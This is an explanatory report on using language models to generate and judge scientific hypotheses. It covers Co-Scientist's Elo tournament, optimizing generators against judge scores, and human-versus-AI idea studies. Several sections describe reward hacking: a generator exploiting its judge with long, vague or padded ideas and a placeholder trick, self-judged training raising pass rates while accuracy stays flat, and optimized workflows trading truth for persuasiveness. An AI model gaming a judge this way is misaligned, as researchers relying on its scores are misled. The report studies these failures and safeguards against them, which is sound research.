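A generator and its judge are most likely to share errors when they are the same model, as in Google's Co-Scientist. Copies of Gemini 2.0, a Google language model, write hypotheses, review them, debate them in pairs and pick the winners. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) described the system in the preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist*, and *Nature* published a later version in May 2026. For the preprint, they checked the system's ratings against exam questions, sought expert opinions and had some of the hypotheses tested in laboratories, so its rankings can be compared with something besides the model's own judgments.

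### From a research goal to a ranked list

A scientist types in a goal and any constraints on the experiments. The goal might be to find an existing drug that could treat acute myeloid leukemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. A supervising program divides the work among several agents, which are all the same language model with different instructions.

1. The Generation agent searches for papers and writes hypotheses. It sometimes writes out an imaginary debate among scientists and draws a hypothesis from that.
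2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It can search the web, work through the proposed mechanism step by step, or split the hypothesis into its assumptions and check them one at a time.
3. The Ranking agent gives every new hypothesis a rating of 1200 and matches it against others. For highly rated pairs it writes a debate over several turns before naming a winner, and for the rest it makes a quicker comparison.
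4. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones by combining, simplifying or extending them. These enter the tournament as new competitors, and the originals stay in.
5. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates, including common reasons for winning and losing. The program adds its summary to the other agents' prompts, and the cycle repeats.

At the end, the scientist receives an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses. Scientists can also add their own ideas and reviews along the way.

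The Evolution and Meta-review agents use the results of early matches to shape later hypotheses. They do this entirely through the text in the prompts, because Gottweis and colleagues didn't train Gemini any further. Without these agents, the tournament would be ordinary best-of-many selection.

### What an Elo rating measures

Elo ratings come from chess. If hypotheses $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the standard formula for the probability that $A$ wins is

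$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

After the match, $A$'s new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far a single result can move a rating.

Suppose $A$ has a rating of 1400, $B$ has just entered at 1200, and $K$ is 32, a common value in chess. The formula gives $A$ a 76% chance of winning. If $A$ wins, it gains only 7.7 points, because a win was likely. If $B$ wins, it gains 24.3 points and $A$ loses the same number, so $B$ moves to 1224.3 and $A$ to 1375.7.

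This calculation doesn't depend on whether either hypothesis is true. Each match only moves points from one hypothesis to the other, so if they all enter at 1200, the average stays at 1200 whether all of them are true or all are false. For the same reason, a rating of 1500 on one research goal can't be compared with a rating of 1500 on another.

The top rating can rise even when no hypothesis is better than the others. Suppose a hundred equally good hypotheses start with a rating of 1200, and the judge picks each winner by tossing a coin. After a few dozen matches each, their ratings would have a standard deviation of about 53 points, and the leader would be rated about 1330. Someone watching the top rating climb might think the system was making progress.

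Gottweis and colleagues found that, across 203 research goals, ratings rose as the system spent more time on each goal. Picking winners at random could produce some of the early rise, but it wouldn't favor later hypotheses over earlier ones, so a sustained rise probably means that the judge consistently picked the later ones. They may have been better ideas, or the system may have learned to present them better.

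Better presentation alone can raise a hypothesis's rating substantially. Suppose each revision beats the previous version 60% of the time, only because it is better written. A 60% chance of winning corresponds to a rating gap of 70 points, so five revisions produce a gap of about 350, and the last version would beat the first 88% of the time. The claim would be no more likely to be true, and less likely if the revisions also added unsupported details.

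Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are the system's own evaluation and aren't based on independent ground truth. The same caution applies to their finding that Co-Scientist outperformed other models on 15 research goals written by experts, because they also measured performance with Elo ratings.

### What the feedback could teach

Suppose the judge tends to pick hypotheses that name a molecular pathway. The Meta-review agent reports that winning hypotheses name one. With that feedback in its prompt, the Generation agent starts naming a pathway in every hypothesis, even when it has found no evidence for one.

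Once nearly every hypothesis names a pathway, naming one is no longer a sign that a hypothesis is true. The generator has learned to match the judge's preference without learning anything about which pathways are real.

The same loop can also improve the hypotheses. If drug candidates keep losing debates because they would be toxic at the required dose, the feedback will prompt the Generation agent to consider the dose. Whether the loop raises the share of true hypotheses depends on how often the judge's reasons are good.

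Using one model throughout makes its mistakes harder to catch. If, for example, Gemini wrongly treats a certain protein as active in liver cells, the Generation agent may build a hypothesis on this error, the Reflection agent may accept it, and the error may go unchallenged in the debate because the same model writes both sides. More matches would make the ranking more stable but wouldn't remove the shared error.

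Looking things up is the main protection against this. According to Google DeepMind (2026), Co-Scientist checks claims against the literature and databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins. This can catch an error about the protein if someone has measured its activity and published the result. It helps less with the new part of a hypothesis, which nobody has tested. The literature also leaves out many failed experiments, so a search may find only the evidence in a hypothesis's favor. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the *Nature* papers on Co-Scientist and on Robin, a similar system, both call for better access to negative and unpublished results.

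It is still unclear whether Co-Scientist's feedback favors persuasive hypotheses over true ones. The closest evidence is Yang and Shi's experiment, in which optimizing a generator's instructions and workflow for a judge's ratings raised the ratings and lowered precision. Co-Scientist's meta-review similarly changes the generator's instructions based on the judge's verdicts. However, Yang and Shi's judge rated novelty and quality, while Co-Scientist's debates also cover correctness, so the effect could be smaller or absent in Co-Scientist.

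One test would be to run the same research goals with and without the meta-review. A model from another company could compare the early and late hypotheses from each run, and a laboratory could test a random sample of them. If the feedback mainly leads the system to produce hypotheses that Gemini ranks highly, the late hypotheses should improve on the early ones more in Gemini's rankings than in the other model's, and should do no better in the laboratory. A high ranking from the other model wouldn't be enough to show that the late hypotheses are more likely to be true, because the two models may share some errors.

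### Does a higher rating mean a better answer?

Gottweis and colleagues' best evidence that ratings track correctness comes from running Co-Scientist on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time.

This result rules out a judge that picks winners at random and shows that, on these questions, the debates don't generally favor wrong answers. The 78.4% figure alone doesn't show how much the tournament contributed. The tournament added little if Gemini's answers were right 75% of the time before ranking, but a lot if they were right only half the time.

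A judge could also do well on GPQA without being able to assess an argument, by answering the question itself and favoring whichever competitor gave the same answer. The top-rated answer would then be right about as often as the judge was. With an open hypothesis, there is no reason to trust the judge's own answer. The judge can check whether the hypothesis fits what is already known, but several incompatible hypotheses may fit equally well.

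Presentation could therefore matter much more, relative to truth, for open hypotheses than for exam questions. Suppose polished writing wins 75% of otherwise even matches, an advantage of about 190 Elo points. Suppose also that on exam questions the judge picks the right answer over an equally polished wrong one 80% of the time, an advantage of about 240 points. If these advantages add, a plain right answer will beat a polished wrong one slightly more often than not. But if the judge picks the true hypothesis only 55% of the time on open questions, truth is worth just 35 points, and a polished false hypothesis will beat a plain true one 71% of the time. The same judge could pass the GPQA check and still rank open hypotheses mainly by how well they were written.

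These percentages are invented. Some of the judge's skill should carry over from exam answers to hypotheses, since a model that can detect a contradiction in one can probably detect it in the other. In Yang and Shi's experiment, Claude Sonnet gained a little precision by choosing among its own claims, which also suggests some skill, though those claims could be checked immediately against a table.

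Gottweis and colleagues also report a test closer to an open question. Biologists wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells, came to exist in many bacterial species. One research group had found an answer through experiments but hadn't published it. When the group put the question to Co-Scientist, the system proposed the same explanation within two days: cf-PICIs interact with the tails of different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria.

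The answer hadn't been published, so this case is better evidence than an exam question would be that the system can reach a correct new hypothesis. But it is a single case, and the people who wrote the question knew the answer, which may have helped them ask a productive question. A much better test of the ratings would use fifty such questions and check how highly the tournament ranked the explanation that the researchers' unpublished experiments supported in each case.

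### Expert opinions and laboratory results

Experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and its average scores were 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Random ranking would give each system an expected average of 2.5, and with only 11 goals, an average of 2.36 could easily be due to chance. The experts' ratings are therefore weak evidence that Co-Scientist's hypotheses were better than the other models', and they are opinions about untested ideas.

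The laboratory results provide actual outcomes. In each case, people chose which of the system's proposals to test.

| Goal | Proposals experts chose from | Tested | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repurposing drugs for AML | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Repurposing drugs with no earlier evidence in AML | – | 3 | 1 |
| New targets for treating liver fibrosis | 15 | 3 | 2 |

In the AML experiments, "active" means the drug inhibited cancer cells in a dish. Some of the candidates in the first row, such as binimetinib and pacritinib, already had preclinical evidence in their favor, so their success is weaker evidence of the system's ability to find something new. The second row is a harder test, and one of its three drugs was active.

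Co-Scientist proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, among the proteins that help control which genes are active in a cell. Researchers chose three targets and tested drugs that act on them in organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs for two of the targets reduced signs of fibrosis.

These results are encouraging, since a system that wrote only persuasive nonsense would be unlikely to produce them, but the samples are very small. For three successes out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Many drugs that inhibit cancer cells in a dish never become treatments. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published papers, notes that the AML drugs would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

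The experiments can't separate the tournament's contribution from the experts'. The experts rejected 25 of the 30 AML candidates and may have recognized the most promising drugs from their own knowledge. As with grant scores, judging the Elo ratings would require testing some low-rated candidates as well.

The success rate also needs a comparison with drugs chosen in other ways. For example, the laboratory could test five cancer drugs picked at random and five picked by experts who hadn't seen Co-Scientist's list. Three out of five would be impressive if one in ten randomly chosen drugs were active, but much less so if half were.

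### A winner that depended on the budget

The winner can depend heavily on the question, as in a more recent case that Infobae recounts from a feature by Elie Dolgin in the September 24, 2026, issue of *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is overactive in most cancers and has resisted decades of attempts to target it. Overnight, the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded 107.

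The remaining strategy was the opposite of what researchers around Pertl had been pursuing. Clusters of proteins help switch on the gene, and a company co-founded by the head of her laboratory works on dissolving them. Co-Scientist instead proposed sticking the clusters together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Pertl's colleague Kalon Overholt said they had never thought of anything like it.

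Pertl and Overholt had spent nearly an hour correcting the system before it began. It had taken the protein clusters to be the drug instead of the target, and had assumed that they always switch genes on, though some switch them off. The two researchers caught these mistakes because they knew the biology. Without their corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem. A tournament among them would still have produced a winner, and might have given no sign that anything was wrong, because every strategy would have shared the same mistakes.

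Some weeks later, Pertl ran the request again, this time with the time and budget of a doctoral project. Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

The rerun shows that ranking first out of 108 was little evidence that Pertl could use the original idea. The first request had left out a condition that mattered to her, and adding it eliminated every candidate. The idea could still be true, and a larger laboratory might reasonably pursue it even if it costs too much for one student to test.

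The second answer was probably more useful to her than another ranked list would have been. An Elo tournament can't produce such an answer by itself, because one hypothesis will have the highest rating even if all of them are hopeless. Rejecting all of them requires a fixed standard, such as a maximum cost or a minimum amount of evidence. A system that reports only its top-rated hypotheses should also report whether they meet such a standard.

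### Robin and the use of results

Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, appeared in *Nature* alongside Co-Scientist. According to Nature Asia, Robin uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and both Robin and Co-Scientist can interpret experimental results and use them to refine their hypotheses. Models from different companies may share fewer errors than two copies of one model, but this helps only if one model checks the other's proposals.

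The researchers used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It identified a process in retinal cells that a drug might change, and proposed a drug that nobody had suggested for the disease before. It then suggested experiments on how the drug might work, which pointed to new potential drug targets. One of its agents, Finch, analyzed the laboratory data. According to Clinical Laboratory International, human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions. As with the AML drugs, the proposed treatments still need preclinical and clinical tests.

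Experimental results can correct a system's initial ranking of its candidates in a way that further debate can't. Suppose a judge overrates drugs that act on a fashionable pathway. Those drugs would stay on top after another hundred matches, but a failed experiment would count against the drug tested, and several failures would count against the pathway. But results can't correct the ranking of a good drug that the judge placed too low for anyone to test.

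## Generators optimized against a judge's score

It is hard to measure how optimizing a generator for a judge's score affects the share of its research ideas that are true. A few experiments have instead measured the effect on questions whose right answers a program can look up.

### Propose, score, update

In the version of reinforcement learning that Salimi and colleagues used, what matters is how an idea's reward compares with those of other ideas for the same question. Their generator wrote eight ideas per question, and their judge gave each idea a reward of 1 or 0. If $r_i$ is the reward for idea $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the group's average, the update depends on the difference

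$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

apart from an adjustment for length. If the judge accepts two ideas out of eight, the average is 0.25, so each accepted idea gets 0.75 and each rejected one gets −0.25. The training program then makes the wording of the accepted ideas more probable and that of the others less so. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every difference is zero and the generator learns nothing.

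What the generator learns therefore depends on how the accepted ideas in a group differ from the rejected ones. If the judge accepts the true ideas and rejects the false ones, the generator will write more true ideas. If all eight ideas are about equally likely to be true but two have more convincing rationales, the generator can learn only to write more convincing rationales.

An optimizer can also update the generator without changing the model's parameters. It rewrites the generator's instructions, tries several versions and keeps the one with the highest score.

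### Claims that a table can check

Yang and Shi used this second kind of update in the experiment mentioned earlier. One of their two tables, NAS-Bench-201, lists the measured accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks. Each network has six connections, and each connection has one of five operations, one of which removes the connection. Each hypothesis is a claim that a particular change to a network helps more (or less) when one of the connections has a certain operation than when it doesn't. A program checks this by averaging the effect of the change over all the networks in each group. The hypothesis counts as true if the averages differ in the stated direction by at least 2 percentage points on all three image datasets.

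Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 are true. The other table, HPOBench, covers 30,000 ways of configuring a simpler network, and 41 of its 296 possible hypotheses are true.

Claude Opus optimized the generator's workflow by reading the results of earlier runs and proposing three new versions in each of three rounds. Opus also judged the output, rating each set of hypotheses from 1 to 10 for novelty and for quality. Yang and Shi evolved the workflow on NAS-Bench-201 with Claude Sonnet as the generator, then applied it unchanged to the other generators and the other table. The comparison below is between the evolved workflow and a single prompt asking for ten hypotheses.

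| Table | Generator | True, single prompt | True, optimized | Judge's total, single prompt | Judge's total, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Sonnet | 79% | 43% | – | – |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Opus | 87% | 28% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT | 69% | 26% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| HPOBench | Sonnet | 82% | 43% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
| HPOBench | Opus | 90% | 42% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
| HPOBench | GPT | 89% | 35% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

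The judge's total, out of 20, rose by less than 2 points in every case, while precision fell by about half or more. The judge didn't score Sonnet's runs on NAS-Bench-201 at this stage, but their total also rose, by 0.67, in a later test.

### Why the optimized claims were less often true

The evolved instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious." One kind concerns what the change replaces, for example that upgrading a weak connection helps more than upgrading a strong one. The other sets a condition that leaves the changed part of the network unused, in which case the change obviously makes no difference. On NAS-Bench-201 these are also the claims most likely to be true. (The second row of this table is broader than the ban, so some of those claims remained.)

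| Condition in the claim | True, among all possible claims | Sonnet's claims, single prompt | Sonnet's claims, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the change replaces | 27.5% | 68% | 3% |
| Another connection is missing | 17.3% | 28% | 23% |
| Anything else | 6.7% | 3% | 74% |

The ban made sense because the judge was prompted to consider whether experts would find the hypotheses surprising. But many claims are obvious to experts because they are true, so a generator that avoids everything experts expect also excludes much of what they know.

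The ban doesn't explain the whole fall. On HPOBench, every optimized claim belonged to the "anything else" category, and only 35 to 43% were true, compared with 80 to 96% of the claims in that category that the same generators wrote from a single prompt. On NAS-Bench-201, the single prompt produced too few claims in that category for a comparison.

Yang and Shi checked whether the search for novelty produced more surprising truths, which could have justified the lower precision. They counted the true claims that other models had rated less than 50% likely. The count fell in four of the six pairings of generator and table. On NAS-Bench-201, for example, Opus went from about 7.0 such claims per run of ten to 2.75.

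The judge could partly recognize true claims. In 72 runs before any optimization, its quality rating had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of true hypotheses. Its novelty rating was higher for sets of claims that other models judged unlikely. Adding the two ratings let gains in novelty hide a loss of quality. When Yang and Shi had GPT rate the same sets, it rated the optimized claims higher on novelty and lower on quality in all six pairings, so its total hardly changed. A developer who tracked the two ratings separately would have had a warning.

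These results all come from one workflow, produced by a single run of the optimizer. Another run might have found a harmless way to raise the score. The claims are also much narrower than most research ideas, and the models may have seen the tables during training. On those tables, even the lowest precision after optimization, 26%, was more than twice the base rate. On a private table where about 3% of claims are true, precision fell from 40% to 3%, no better than chance, but that test had only eight runs per condition.

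### Drafting thirty claims and keeping ten

The same study also found a workflow that made the claims better. In this case, the optimizer's score counted true claims that other models had doubted, so truth was part of the target. In the workflow, Sonnet drafted thirty claims and then chose ten in a separate step. Its instructions were to keep claims that it thought were at least 55% likely to be true but expected other models to rate below 50%.

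Yang and Shi evaluated this workflow with a measure called excess truth. They had a panel of other models rate every possible claim without seeing the data, then adjusted these ratings to match how often such claims are true. If $\pi_h$ is the adjusted probability for claim $h$, and $T_h$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, then a run's excess truth is

$$R = \sum_h (T_h - \pi_h).$$

A true claim that the panel considered 30% likely adds 0.7 to $R$, while a false one with the same rating subtracts 0.3. If eight of a run's ten claims are true and the panel expected six, $R$ is 2.

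Sonnet's average $R$ rose from 1.10 with a single prompt to 2.87 with the two-step workflow, and precision rose slightly. The selection step seems to account for most of the gain, because choosing ten claims at random from the same drafts gave only 1.32. Asking Sonnet to keep the claims most likely to be true gave 0.91. Those claims were true about as often, but the panel had expected most of them.

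Yang and Shi had picked this workflow out of 19 evaluations after seeing the results, which risks the optimizer's curse, so they tested it again on fresh runs. The gain over the single prompt shrank only from 1.98 to 1.77, but it depends heavily on a few repeated claims. The 240 claims the workflow kept included only 93 distinct ones, and removing the ten most influential reduces the gain to 0.07. Allowing for this repetition widens the 90% interval from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. If Sonnet's own ratings replace the panel's, the interval includes zero.

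The largest single contribution to the workflow's 1.77 gain came from avoiding one false claim. Sonnet often proposed that a certain operation helps less when an earlier connection is missing, and the panel thought this 97% likely. The effect goes in the stated direction on all three datasets, but on one it is 1.93 points, just under the required 2, so the claim counts as false. About 0.73 of the gain came from avoiding false claims, and most of those claims were near misses like this one.

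It isn't clear why the selection step works. When Yang and Shi asked Sonnet separately how likely each claim was, it rated only 27% of the claims it had kept at 55% or higher, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. This suggests it wasn't following the rule as written. They confirmed the gain only for Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201. When applied to claims GPT had already written, the rule did better than picking the most likely claims for one table but not for the other.

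Excess truth can also mislead a developer who looks at nothing else. GPT's $R$ on NAS-Bench-201 rose by 1.04 under the judge-optimized workflow, even though its precision fell to 26%. The panel had also doubted most of those claims, so the false ones lowered $R$ only slightly. Yang and Shi therefore count a rise in $R$ as an improvement only if precision stays at at least 80% of its previous level.

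An earlier version of their measure had a worse flaw. They asked the panel only for the probability that an effect was higher under the stated condition, and treated the remainder as the probability that it was lower. That remainder included the possibility of no difference, which the panel usually thought likely. As a result, none of the true "lower" claims could count as surprising, although they made up more than half of all true claims. Three rounds of preregistered tests seemed to confirm that Claude models found more surprising truths after reading the results of cheap experiments. Every claim had been checked against a table, but this didn't prevent the mistake in scoring surprise. An outside audit found the mistake, and the benefit disappeared once it was corrected.

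### A model that learned to convince itself

Yang and Shi changed only the text around their models. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, changed a model's parameters by training it on its own verdicts. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each school math problem and judged them without an answer key. Training then made the answers it had accepted more probable relative to those it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy.

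After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 new problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%. In a control experiment that rewarded matching the correct answer, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between accuracy and the judge's pass rate didn't widen. The judge's verdicts therefore seem to have caused the inflation.

In one of Zhou's three training runs, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. The likelihood ratio from the earlier arithmetic therefore fell from about 1.5 to 1.07. An accepted answer had a 28% chance of being right before training and a 21% chance afterward, barely more than an answer picked at random.

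Zhou had made the model unusually bad at math on purpose, by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a short, fixed answer format. This matters because the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong:

$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

With reasoning on, the model started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only about 9 percentage points. On a set of factual questions that it mostly got right, no gap appeared. A gap as large as 74 points can therefore occur when most answers are wrong, but we shouldn't expect one from every model that grades itself. Most new hypotheses in many fields are false, so generators working on open scientific questions may well be wrong most of the time even without a deliberate handicap.

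Inflation also wasn't inevitable. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a model from a different company, the pass rate rose in three of five training runs and stayed roughly flat in the other two.

Selection alone produced a similar gap on programming problems. When a judge chose among 16 programs instead of taking the first, the difference between its pass rate and the true success rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

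Human judges are vulnerable too. Yang and Shi cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's approval, can make the model more convincing without making it more correct. Replacing a model judge with a panel of scientists would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

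### Rewarding ideas that match a real paper

Research ideas have no answer key, so Salimi and colleagues rewarded the generator when its idea matched the central method of a real paper on the same question. They reasoned that language models are better at recognizing similarity than novelty. The papers were roughly the top half, by review score, of those from two leading machine-learning conferences. The reward therefore favors ideas that reviewers have already liked. This standard is more demanding than a model's opinion, but it is still a form of approval.

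The generator exploited early versions of the judge by writing ideas that were very long, vague, or full of specific but irrelevant detail. Its most successful exploit was the placeholder trick described at the start of this report. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the training data, then climbed sharply and was close to its maximum by the eleventh. On a chart, this would have looked like a breakthrough, and the researchers discovered the trick only by reading outputs that had received full marks.

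Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty ways of prompting the judge, testing them on 177 examples labeled by seven experts. With a single call to the model, 85% of the ideas the judge rewarded were real matches. In the final design, two copies of a model debate whether the idea matches the paper and a third decides. Every idea this version rewarded was a real match, but it recognized only 30% of the matches. The researchers accepted that loss because an undeserved reward reinforces bad behavior in the generator, whereas a missed one only slows training.

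The perfect score may overstate how reliable the judge would be in training. The researchers had used the same 177 examples to choose the design, so some of its success may be luck. Matches were also much more common in the examples than they probably are in training. The reported accuracy implies that about 55 of the 177 were real matches and about 120 were not. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of mismatches could easily accept none of those 120. But if only 10 of every 1,000 ideas in training are real matches, that judge would reward 3 of them and about 10 mismatches, so roughly three-quarters of the rewards would go to mismatches.

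Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained generator's ideas scored higher than the original model's for novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The trained generator had also picked its best idea out of ten, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the study didn't test whether the trained generator's proposals work any better.

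### Rewarding distance from the literature

Other developers have rewarded ideas for differing from existing papers. The novelty reward in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* is the same for every idea whose distance from existing papers passes a threshold.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way raised its average novelty score from 49 to 62. The paper illustrates the change with a proposal for predicting the three-dimensional structure of RNA. Before training, the model's proposal combined two standard components. Afterward, it included a "dual-branch transformer," a "differentiable physics engine" and a module for estimating uncertainty. These additions make the proposal more specific and might be good ideas, but a language model can easily add this sort of technical detail to any proposal. The reported results don't include a test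 of whether the new design would predict RNA structures better.

They don't include feasibility scores either. Feasibility was already a weak point in the paper's wider benchmark of idea generation, where the best model scored only 22.9 out of 100. Salimi and colleagues' results suggest that it could get worse. When a model judge compared pairs of ideas for the same questions, their training raised the novelty score from 1.15 to 4.26 out of 5 but lowered feasibility from 5.00 to 1.39.

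Once an idea passes the threshold, the dissimilarity reward doesn't increase as the idea moves further from the literature. This limit is useful because it keeps the reward from pushing the generator toward ever stranger ideas.

### Comparing the safeguards

Using several judges helped Salimi and colleagues but not Zhou. After training a generator against a single judge, Zhou submitted its wrong answers to models from three companies and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. In the most favorable training run, 55% of the wrong answers still passed, up from 44% before training. When Zhou instead used the three judges' joint verdict as the training reward, they accepted 73% of wrong answers after training, and a fourth judge that was not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%. The generator had apparently found errors that all the models share.

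The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Salimi and colleagues' judges had a real paper to compare each idea with, while Zhou's had only the answer. Zhou's judges also voted separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether a debate would have exposed more of the errors. A new hypothesis has no matching paper, so its judge is in a position more like that of Zhou's judges.

Zhou's remedy was to make the judge commit to an answer before assessing the one it was shown. A judge that was only told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but when it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the generator's answer. When used as a training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented the inflation but left the generator's accuracy roughly unchanged.

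The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the math problems when working alone, but on the programming problems, committing to an answer first slightly increased the weakest judge's inflation. Zhou leaves applying the remedy to open-ended outputs to future work.

A judge could predict the result of the experiment proposed to test a hypothesis before reading the generator's argument, so that a persuasive argument couldn't sway the prediction. But a judge that predicts yes-or-no results correctly 60% of the time, whichever answer is true, would still accept 40% of false hypotheses. It would also accept any false hypothesis that rests on a mistake the judge and generator share.

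Developers can mix in questions whose answers they already know, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the judge's ability. Zhou used hidden answers to detect the inflation, and Yang and Shi recommend reporting precision on a checkable subset alongside any judge's score. If the judge's score rises while precision on those questions stays flat or falls, the developers should stop and read the outputs. The known answers must stay out of the training reward. The questions also need to resemble the open ones closely, because a generator could stay accurate on facts that can be looked up in a table while its untested hypotheses get worse.

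## What happens when highly rated ideas are carried out

A direct way to check a judge's scores is to carry out the ideas and see how well they work. Co-Scientist's laboratory tests did this for a handful of its proposals but included no human proposals for comparison. Researchers at Stanford used two stages to compare AI and human ideas for better ways to prompt language models.

For the first stage, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each on one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving factual accuracy. Each had ten days and received $300, plus $1,000 if their idea was among the five best.

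A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It retrieved related papers, drafted 4,000 ideas per topic and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. Claude then compared these in pairs over five rounds, and the highest-ranked went to the reviewers. Si picked the best model ideas by hand for a second set.

Seventy-nine reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them. For novelty, the human ideas averaged 4.9, Claude's top-ranked ideas 5.6 and the hand-picked ones 5.8. Both differences from the human ideas were statistically significant. Claude's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

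In the second stage, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from the first stage, 24 from the model and 19 from people. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning its source. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the papers and code.

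| Score (1–10) | Model, before | Model, after | Change | Human, before | Human, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Reviewers predict an idea's effectiveness before it is carried out and judge it from the experimental results afterward. On their scale, an overall score of 3 or 4 means rejection from a major conference, so the average finished project in both groups fell below the standard for acceptance.

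The fall in scores between proposal and finished project is called the ideation-execution gap. It was significantly larger for the model's ideas on all four scores. The human ideas scored higher on all four once the projects were finished, but that reversal could be due to chance if each idea counts once. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human lead is significant on everything except novelty. Counting each idea once is safer because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

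On effectiveness, the model's ideas scored 1.17 points higher than the human ideas before they were carried out and 0.66 lower afterward, so their score fell by 1.83 points more. The evidence that reviewers overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that the human ideas were better.

Within each group, scores before execution were a poor guide to scores afterward. For the model's ideas, the correlations were −0.02 for novelty, −0.32 for excitement, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 overall. For the human ideas, they ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. With only 24 ideas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be distinguishable from zero, so these results don't rule out modest skill. But the scores before execution were very noisy. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on whether the idea belonged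 among the best or the worst only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What reviewers noticed only afterward

Some reviewers in the first stage scored ideas on the assumption that they would work. One wrote that a model's proposal for reducing bias would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough." After execution, nearly all reviewers considered the results. One gave a low overall score to a method for making replies more empathetic because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

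The second panel also found problems that the first had rarely mentioned, including missing comparisons with existing methods, unusual measures of success and high computing requirements. Careless work on the model's ideas doesn't seem to explain these problems, since both groups of projects received the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for following the proposal, though the people working on human ideas spent longer on them, an average of 113 hours compared with 94 for the model's ideas.

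The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because an experiment can't make an idea less new. The second panel could count papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, including some that appeared after the first stage, but this rule applied to the human ideas too. Perhaps disappointing results lowered reviewers' opinion of a project in general, which would fit the correlation of 0.81 between changes in the novelty score and changes in the overall score.

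### How much could be regression to the mean

The model's ideas were the highest-rated from a long list, while each person wrote only one. The optimizer's curse therefore seems an obvious explanation for the gap, since ideas picked for their high scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again (regression to the mean).

But Claude or Si selected the ideas, and other people then gave them the scores in the table. In the earlier statistical model, the highest-scoring of 100 ideas had a score of 3.5 and a true quality of 1.8. A second judge with independent errors would give that idea 1.8 on average, so its score would not fall further when it was carried out. If the two judges shared half of their error variance, the second would give it about 2.7 on average, and its score would fall by about 0.9 when it was carried out.

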